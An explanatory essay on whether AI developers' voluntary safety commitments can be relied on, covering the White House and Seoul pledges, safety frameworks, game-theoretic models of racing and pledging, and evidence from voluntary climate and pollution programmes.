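# Can voluntary commitments by AI developers be relied on?

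## What have AI developers promised, and what would it mean to rely on a promise?

A voluntary commitment in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is a company's public promise to act in a way that no law required when the company made it. The most important promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, publish what they learn about them and, in some circumstances, delay or stop work on a model. The European Union has imposed legal duties on developers through its AI Act. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of AI policy elsewhere centres on what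 companies voluntarily agree to do.

### Three kinds of promise

Some promises are government-brokered pledges. Officials agree on a text with several companies, the companies all sign it, and the government announces the result. Nobody can quietly edit the text afterwards, but it tends to be general because it has to suit every signatory.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. It can run to dozens of pages and go into far more detail than a joint pledge, but the developer can also revise it.

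A chief executive who tells an interviewer or a legislative committee that the company would hold back a dangerous model has also made a promise. The promise usually comes without a definition of "dangerous", a procedure or a date, so outsiders have little to check it against later.

### From the White House in 2023 to the White House in 2026

The first large pledge came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The companies promised red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts deliberately try to make a model do harm. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The other commitments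 were to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment in that document mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading products of the day. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the White House changed the threshold for the September group from the industry's most powerful model to the signatory's own most powerful model.

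Also in September 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework based on an idea from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that is directly caused by an AI model and would not have occurred otherwise. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said the most notable part of the policy was a promise to pause scaling its models or delay their deployment whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

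OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own frameworks, and in May 2024 governments asked the rest of the industry to follow. At a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Governments therefore brokered the Seoul pledge, but its main content is a promise by each company to write its own framework. Many companies had written one by the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter essay written from that summit, Wildeford counted new frameworks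 from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

The most recent pledges are again American. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the Trump administration met the leading developers in August 2026 and settled a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models, but officials kept the text private. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The request seems reasonable, since the public cannot hold a company to terms that only the company and the government have read.

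On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (the White House Accord). The one-page text covers internal controls and outside audits and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and signatories met on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out.

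### If-then commitments

The Seoul pledge and the early frameworks both make a kind of promise called an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place, or will delay until they are ready. This form is appealing because people who disagree about AI can agree on it. It requires safeguards when dangerous models arrive, and little beyond the cost of testing if they never do.

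A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, works through one case in detail. The "tripwire" in this case is a model's ability to act as an expert adviser on weapons. The example involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if talking with it would give that person a substantial chance (the primer suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one.

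This gives the developer two duties. First, it may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, which requires a defence against jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its own rules. Second, it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, and in practice should probably pause development once it sees warning signs.

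The "if" is the harder half to determine. Nobody is going to run a decisive experiment, which would mean giving novices the model and a laboratory and seeing whether they produced a weapon. Developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. A cautious developer therefore leaves a buffer and acts when the tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

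The "then" part of an if-then commitment can also be vague. In 2024, OpenAI's framework ruled out deploying any model whose risk still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework let the company decide case by case which safeguards a given capability level required. Both are if-then commitments, but a breach of OpenAI's would be much easier to detect.

An if-then commitment may also contain an escape clause, which lets the company stop following the commitment in stated circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment primer offers one that applies when another developer, which is not following the commitment, is close to building more capable models.

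### Why governments accept voluntary measures

Even a government that believes a technology could kill thousands of people may settle for a promise, partly for speed. A statute has to get through a legislature, while the companies that made commitments in July 2023 took them on immediately.

Governments also know less than the companies do about what to require. Testing for dangerous capabilities is a young field, and as of 2024 most proposals for turning "adequate safeguards" into specific practices came from the developers themselves. AI models also keep changing. Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously developing a dangerous new power. A rule written for last year's model could miss the danger or forbid something harmless, and bad rules are hard to get rid of. Wildeford cites America's National Environmental Policy Act,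 whose full reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed even clean energy projects.

Voluntary measures let companies experiment. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can meet the same goal in different ways and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. They can also apply one approach across countries with different legal systems.

Supporters of voluntary commitments are most persuaded by the argument that these commitments test practices that could later become law. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before American regulators built formal rules on them, and Wildeford expects AI company policies to develop the same way. Companies have also made this argument. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, then its vice-president of global affairs, said the 2023 commitments contributed concrete practices to the laws that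 policymakers were considering. The Biden White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

That argument depends on the law arriving in time. Aviation had decades to develop its laws and could learn from crashes, just as a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford broadly favours voluntary commitments but doubts that AI will allow the same learning from failure, because the first serious failure might be too large to recover from. The Carnegie Endowment primer described a scenario in which regulation built on if-then commitments arrived as early as about 2026. In September 2026, the newest American text was another voluntary one, with legislation mentioned as a later possibility.

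A promise can also make people think the problem is under control, which is worse than delay. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. The primer's author did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. That concession deserves some weight because it comes from someone who helped develop the if-then idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it.

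### Four tests

To rely on a promise is to act differently because of it. A legislature that relies on a developer's promise to test its models holds off on requiring the tests by law. Whether that is wise depends on whether the developer keeps the promise, whether the promise changed what the developer does, whether it lasts when keeping it goes against the developer's interests, and whether keeping it would be enough to control the risk.

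It can be hard to check whether a company kept its word. Before Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on the eight commitments from 2023, they had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had met them. Two of the researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each, and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. Vague wording was a main source of disagreement. For example, it was unclear what would count as "empowering" a trust and safety team. The researchers also used only public documents, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it scored the same as one that broke it.

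Additionality is the part of a company's behaviour that would not have happened without the commitment. The 2023 text gives reason to doubt that it added much, given its description of robust red-teaming as essential to building successful products and its request that companies treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. A sensible company would do a fair amount of both without making a commitment. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, and Wang and colleagues remark that the market clearly rewards them for it. Promising to do what one already does is not wrong, and the public still benefits from the testing, but a government that gave up a law in return for such a promise gained nothing from the exchange. Evidence of additionality is usually thin, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done if it had not signed. Wang and colleagues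 recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything.

A company can also make a genuine promise and later abandon it under pressure. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it withdrew the commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The change may have been right on the merits, as Wildeford allows, but it still let down anyone who had relied on the pledge. This problem is especially acute for safety promises, such as those in Anthropic's RSP, which the company has since rewritten. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a model approaches the threshold, so years of compliance before that point are weak evidence of what the company will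 do when it gets there.

Last, a company might make real sacrifices to keep a promise and still barely reduce the danger. The threshold may be set in the wrong place, or the tests may miss what the model can do. A given capability also gets cheaper to build over time, so developers who have promised nothing can build it too. Even some large companies haven't signed every commitment. Microsoft signed in 2023, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting of September 2026 without signing the Accord.

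The four answers can differ widely for the same promise. A hypothetical developer, Tarn, promises that outside biologists will test each major new model for help with weapons before release. Over two years Tarn releases three models, and outside biologists test all three, so an auditor would find a perfect record. But Tarn had hired the same biologists a year before the promise because its hospital clients insisted, and it would have kept hiring them anyway. Each test took two weeks and delayed no release. Then a rival releases a stronger model. Tarn's fourth model needs a two-month test, and Tarn announces a revised policy that allows testing after release. Because it gives notice first, Tarn never breaks its promise, but it drops the promise as soon as keeping it would cause a delay. Even if Tarn had waited the two months, it had promised only to test and had named no result that would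 stop a release. It could have read a report that the model coaches novices through making a pathogen and still released it the next morning.

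## When does keeping a safety promise pay?

Tarn kept its promise for as long as it lost nothing by doing so. A legislature deciding whether to rely on a company like Tarn needs to know what the company will do when keeping the promise would hurt it. That depends largely on how much the company gains by keeping its word compared with breaking it.

### The incentives on each side

Safe products sell better, at least when the buyer is the person at risk. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, which few people would pay much for. A reputation for keeping promises also helps with hiring, because engineers who can build frontier models are scarce and some of them care what their employer does, as Google learned from the Project Maven protests. If someone sues after an accident, a company that followed its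 published procedures probably has a better defence than one that ignored them. Legislators may choose not to regulate a well-behaved industry. The company also avoids losing customers and revenue to an accident.

A developer that breaks a safety promise mostly gains time. If it skips a two-month test, it can sell its best model for two more months, and may win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Skipping promised safety research also frees up chips to train the next model or serve paying users, and investors who paid for the chips want a return on them.

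Several rewards for keeping a safety promise are weaker than they look. A company's reputation suffers only if outsiders find out that it broke a promise. Avoided regulation benefits the whole industry, so a company can enjoy it while others do the work, which economists call free riding. If five developers test their models so carefully that Congress drops a bill, a sixth developer avoids it too. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, found that voluntary restraint may prevent legislation, but if it doesn't, regulators may demand more from the companies that showed the most restraint.

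### Two firms and a prize of 100

In a simple example, two firms share a market worth 100, and each has promised to finish its safety tests before releasing a model. If both keep the promise or both break it, each gets 50. If only one breaks it, that firm reaches customers first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other.

Each firm that breaks the promise adds a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cost each firm 100 and society 10,000. Each breach therefore costs each firm an expected 5. If only one firm breaks the promise, it ends up with 75 and the other with 15. If both break it, each loses an expected 10 and ends up with 40.

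| One firm's expected payoff | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the promise | 50 | 15 |
| Firm breaks the promise | 75 | 40 |

A firm gains 25 by breaking the promise, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore break it and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had kept it. Each breach also causes society an expected loss of 500, but the firm responsible counts only its own loss of 5.

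Trust doesn't solve this problem, since a firm that is certain its rival will keep the promise still gains 25 by breaking it. The risk of the accident would deter the firm only if the accident cost it more than 600, six times the value of the whole market. A real company can't lose more than it owns, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt it, the prospect of a worse one doesn't deter it more.

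An expected penalty above 25 would deter a breach. If outsiders catch only one breach in five, the penalty itself has to be above 125.

The firms may also meet again. Say they play the same game every year and a single breach ends cooperation for good. A firm that breaks the promise gains 25 in the first year and then loses 10 every year, because it gets 40 instead of 50. The outcome depends on its discount factor, $\delta$, which is how much a payoff of 1 next year is worth to the firm today. Keeping the promise pays if

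$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 75 + \frac{40\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 25/35$, or about 0.71.

A patient firm can easily meet that condition if it expects the game to continue, but it may not if the race could end soon. If the firm values next year at 95 percent of this year but sees a 40 percent chance that this year will settle the contest, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, which is too low, and the firm does better by breaking its promise. If both firms know which round is the last, they will break the promise in that round because they have no later cooperation to lose. Keeping the promise in the round before can't preserve cooperation either, so they will break it then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

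Promises are harder to sustain in a winner-take-all market. If a lone breaker takes all 100, the gain from breaking rises to 45 and the required discount factor to 45/55, or about 0.82. Secrecy also raises the required discount factor, to about 0.85 if the original breach stays hidden for two years and the breaker collects 75 twice.

AI developers compete over many models, which should give them more reason to keep their safety promises. But a company has little reason to care about later rounds of competition if it expects one model to decide the whole contest, perhaps because that model could automate AI research.

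### Volunteering just enough to avoid a law

A company may keep a promise because the alternative is a law. Herbert Phillips, the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote him in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and model the strategy, using pollution as their example.

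The firms move first and choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a stricter law, which would take time and money. If they campaign, the firms lobby against them, and the contest determines the rule. The firms then produce and sell their goods. Because the firms can foresee what consumers will do, they voluntarily cut just enough pollution that a campaign isn't worth the time and money.

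To simplify, suppose a campaign would cost the public 4 and win it safety measures worth 10. If firms volunteer measures worth slightly more than 6, the campaign would add less than the 4 it costs, so the public doesn't campaign. If the campaign would cost 12, more than it could win, it poses no threat and firms volunteer nothing. If it would cost only 0.5, firms would have to volunteer almost everything the law would require to prevent it, and they may prefer to risk the political fight. So firms volunteer when campaigning is neither hopeless nor very easy. Maxwell and colleagues draw the odd conclusion that subsidising the public's lobbying could leave both sides worse off, because firms might stop volunteering.

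Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on American data. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation covered those chemicals. Releases were lower in states where more residents belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. They adjusted for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join such groups. Membership could still partly reflect something else, such as customers who prefer clean companies. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* points out that voluntary agreements often appear where the threat of regulation is weak, so pre-emption can't explain all of them.

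In the model, the public usually gains when firms head off a law this way, because it could still have campaigned but preferred what the firms had offered. This result depends on the voluntary cuts being binding, as they are when a firm builds them into its factory. An AI developer can make a promise, wait for a bill to fail and then revise the promise after its opponents have stopped campaigning. The public then has to organise a new campaign, and if it can't, the developer has avoided the law by making a temporary promise.

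Even a binding commitment may be too weak. Maxwell and colleagues found that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary action can be even further from that ideal. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue that firms can use modest rules of their own to prevent stricter public ones.

### How a race erodes safety

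In the two-firm example, a firm either kept its promise or broke it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up. There are $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

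A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when $e$ is 0, and minds losing as much as a disaster when $e$ is 1.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of $s = \mu/(en)$, or full safety if that number is 1 or more. When $\mu$ and the enmity $e$ are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. A larger $\mu$ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

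Information about capability can make this race more dangerous. In the two-team case with full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent if the teams learn their own capabilities or each other's. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to take more risk to stay ahead. This seems to count against promises to publish what AI systems can do, but the teams in this model choose only once, so none can notice that another has cut corners and react.

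The disaster in this model also leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* notes. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that even a disaster on that scale may not deter everyone. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

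Dziuda, writing for the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), argues that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* makes a related argument about states, that a catastrophe shared by all the racers does not affect each one's decision about when to move.

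In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. But when there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. This is one reason the policy lesson isn't simply to restrict computing power.

### What happens if one company slows down

A company's promise may do some good even if its rivals have promised nothing. According to the Harris School account, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals have little reason to respond to a policy that the company can revise next month.

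Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the size of this effect in a model with three companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research that makes its models more capable. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies that race spend 50 percent of their computing power on this research and reach the end in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

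If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, but this is only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring. The lone company gives up most of its chance of winning while its rivals continue to create danger. The common rule wouldn't last as a voluntary pledge either, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

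These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common rule leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. A modest slowdown by one company can also make its rivals speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins.

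A winner-take-all market has a clearer effect. When Gan doubled how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize, research rose to its upper limit of 95 percent of computing power and the risk reached 81 percent. Halving this effect cut research to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. Even if the Accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent, partly because the companies would race faster as safety improved. Most of the risk could therefore remain even if every company kept its promises.

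Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that firms can restrain themselves without government. They model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, $g$. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate $\beta$.

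Whether the firms slow down depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the extra profit from racing outweighs it and the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, constant racing isn't stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't. Between these cutoffs, either a safe pace or constant racing can last. For example, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

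The middle range resembles the repeated version of the two-firm game with patient players. Each firm keeps to a safe pace because it expects the other to do the same, but to race if the first speeds up. Trust matters a great deal here, which fits OpenAI's claim that companies are more likely to take precautions when they're confident that competitors will too.

Hidden progress makes this cooperation harder because a company that works on a model in secret before releasing it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the rival can react soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model couldn't respond to each other. Real developers can, so openness about unreleased models seems more likely to support a promise than to undermine it.

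In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the danger to their own profits restrains firms. In the two-firm example, a breach carried an expected loss of 5 for the firm and 500 for society. A company can therefore take a risk that is far too large for everyone else because its own expected loss is too small to deter it.

### Pledges with penalties attached

A promise can also affect behaviour by exposing the company to punishment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this with a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe development costs more. Unsafe development is $s$ times as fast, but has a probability $p_r$ of causing a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's gains.

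For a short race, the model's results fall into three ranges, depending on the probability of disaster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, taking risks is best for the developers as a group when that probability is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, safety is best for the group and developers choose it anyway. Between those two values, safety would be better for the group, but developers gradually move towards unsafe development.

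Punishing all unsafe work can help in the middle zone, but it also discourages useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both sides agree. This makes it a conditional commitment, which is a promise that binds only if named others make or keep the same promise. Developers who pledge and then cut corners face a penalty that slows them down, while those who openly decline to pledge face no penalty.

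At the lower end of the middle zone, the developers who do best pledge, behave safely with others who pledge, punish those who break their pledge, and cut corners with anyone who refuses. Refusing to pledge gains a developer little against these developers, because they cut corners in response. In the low-risk zone, developers who openly refuse to pledge do best, so the option to pledge doesn't suppress useful risk-taking. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalties.

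This is encouraging for voluntary commitments, though the result depends largely on the penalties. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledge and then cheat. The model also assumes that developers can see who cheated. It defines the best outcome by what developers earn, so the low-risk zone ignores harm to outsiders. If an accident could cost society 10,000, a 30 percent chance of disaster would hardly justify letting developers opt out.

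### Must a frontier company maximise profit?

The models mostly represent AI companies as competitors trying to win a prize. Some companies claim to care about more than winning. One pessimistic argument is that their motives make little difference, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier.

According to this argument, only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for the computing power. They have to justify the spending, and they'd be reluctant to fund a company that might build an expensive model and then decline to release it for the public's sake, when they could fund a less cautious rival instead. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to act as its funders wish, whatever its founders believe. Even if nobody is dishonest, its safety framework lasts only until it becomes inconvenient, and its policy staff end up favouring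 rules that suit the business.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives the argument some support. When the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power within days, and Altman returned. Meta's experience also supports it. In 2024 Meta was a leading developer with no safety framework, and its business didn't visibly suffer. It did publish a framework by the Paris summit, which suggests that a request from governments can get a company to act when customers haven't.

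A company that needs a great deal of money doesn't have to maximise profit, though. It only has to earn or raise enough to build its next model. If it has loyal customers or a lead over its rivals, its managers can give up some of that advantage for safety, and investors may struggle to tell a safety delay from an ordinary one. A company with a mission may also attract staff who would leave if it abandoned the mission, which gives it another reason to keep its promises. But companies have less room for restraint as rivals catch up, and Anthropic cited competition when it rewrote its RSP.

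Mission-driven companies also argue that if they drop out, less careful companies will take their place, so they do more good by staying at the frontier. They may well be right, but this argument makes their promises less reliable, because a company that believes its presence makes the world safer can justify breaking almost any promise that threatens its position.

The more persuasive reply is that safety often helps a company make money. Work that makes a model more predictable or better at following instructions also makes it a better product, as even people who make the pessimistic argument accept. But customers pay for safety that protects them, as brakes protect the person who buys a car. A safeguard that stops a stranger from using a model to make a pathogen mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers, and a developer that withholds a model altogether cannot sell it.

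## Did companies keep their voluntary climate commitments?

Voluntary climate commitments provide plenty of evidence about how companies behave under incentives like those AI developers face. Since the early 1990s, thousands of companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions although no law required it. The company pays for the cuts, and almost all of the benefit goes to people who will never buy anything from it. Many of the deadlines have passed, so researchers can compare the results with the promises.

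### A missed target and the law that replaced it

In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that by 2008 the new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on vehicle emission rules, gives the 1995 average as 186 grams, so ACEA was promising a cut of about 25 percent. It also set an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009.

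The carmakers missed the target. European Environment Agency data put the average for all new cars sold in the EU in 2008 at about 154 grams, which meant that roughly 70 percent of the promised cut had been achieved. *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says the failure was already clear by 2006 and inspired the binding law that followed. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gives a gentler account, in which the European Commission had seen progress towards 140 grams but expected the EU to miss its further goal of 120 grams by 2012 without new measures.

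That law set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car by 2012, according to the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009). The European Commission (2009) then stopped monitoring progress towards the industry's promise, saying the law had superseded it.

The promise was weak partly because the target applied to ACEA's whole fleet. No company had its own target, so each could leave the expensive changes to the others. The agreement also contained a non-disclosure clause, according to Transport & Environment, which began its annual reports to publicize carmakers' progress.

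A cut of 32 grams is still substantial, but nobody can say how much of it came from the promise. The promises covered nearly every large company selling cars in Europe, so there was no comparison group of carmakers without one. The EU strategy also relied on tax measures and better information for buyers. Transport & Environment attributed the wave of fuel-saving models in 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes.

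The binding limit carried fines, and average emissions fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the limit applied to every new car. Some of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found a widening gap between official test results and fuel use on the road.

### Would they have cut emissions anyway?

American voluntary programmes are easier to study because many companies stayed out of them and can be compared with those that joined. The comparison can still give the wrong answer because companies choose whether to join, a problem researchers call selection bias.

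Suppose that 50 of 100 power companies are already replacing coal with gas and will cut their emissions by 20 percent whatever happens, while the other 50 will cut nothing. The government then launches a voluntary programme that has no effect on any company's emissions. Because it appeals mainly to companies that can already meet its goals, 40 of the first group join and only 10 of the second. Members cut their emissions by an average of 16 percent and non-members by 4 percent. The programme appears to have produced a cut of 12 percentage points, but the difference comes entirely from which companies joined.

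The bias can also make a useful programme look useless, if the dirtiest companies join because they most need to improve their reputations.

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied Climate Challenge and tried to correct for selection. The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran this programme from 1995 to 2000. The industry hoped to avoid mandatory limits, and the department told utilities that an effective voluntary effort might "negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility chose its own commitment, reported on it every year, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time. The signatories produced about 60 percent of American utilities' emissions.

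Of the 132 large utilities in the sample, 62 signed at the official launch in March 1995, 21 signed later and 49 never signed. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated how likely each utility was to join from factors such as its size, its state's politics and its membership of the trade association. They then tested whether that probability predicted the utility's emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

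Participating utilities as a whole cut their emissions no more than non-participants did. Early joiners cut more than non-participants, while late joiners did not differ significantly from them. How much more the early joiners cut is unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the effect at 14.1 percent, but in their worked example emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a drop of about 70 percent.

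Political pressure, rather than the programme, could explain even the direction of the effect. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealings with regulators. A utility under this pressure might have cut its emissions without any programme. The statistical correction works only if political pressure affects emissions solely through the decision to join, but it could easily affect them directly.

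Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined. But signing let them avoid criticism for not joining, whether or not they then cut emissions. Nine months after the programme's launch, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A government therefore can't judge a programme like this by how many companies sign.

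*Reality Check*, a book edited by Morgenstern and Pizer, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, examined seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their summary for the institute, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, reports that the energy programmes reduced emissions by 0 to 10 percent, and typically by about 5 percent, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

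Companies can keep a climate promise without doing much more than they would have done anyway. In 1995 German industry promised to reduce its fuel consumption by up to 20 percent by 2005, and by 2000 it had already fulfilled most of its commitments. Only the cement industry had enough historical data to compare its progress properly with earlier trends. Its fuel efficiency had improved about as fast under the promise as over the previous two decades, so the promise had produced little or no improvement beyond the existing trend.

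The American programme Climate Wise offered companies technical advice in return for plans and progress reports. It had little or no effect on fuel use, and after two years researchers could find no effect of any kind. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a rebate of almost their entire carbon tax if they signed an efficiency agreement, and they had to repay the whole rebate if they didn't follow through. Those agreements produced savings of 2 to 8 percent. Stronger incentives only slightly changed what each company did, but they persuaded many more companies to take part.

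The 33/50 programme seems to have done much better, but studies disagree about whether it caused the improvement. The US Environmental Protection Agency started it in 1991 and asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Companies exceeded that goal, though some of the decline came from binding rules, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Several studies still credited the programme with a large effect, but one that left out two chemicals covered by the Protocol found that taking part led to higher releases.

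*The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, by Morgenstern and Pizer, estimates an overall reduction of probably no more than 5 percent, though they admit that self-selection hampered their evaluation. They think voluntary programmes make sense when a law would take a long time or lacks political support, but find it hard to argue for them when society wants a dramatic change in behaviour. Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and reached a similarly disappointing result, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall suggested that the programmes' goals were too weak, and that companies outside them might have set themselves harder goals.

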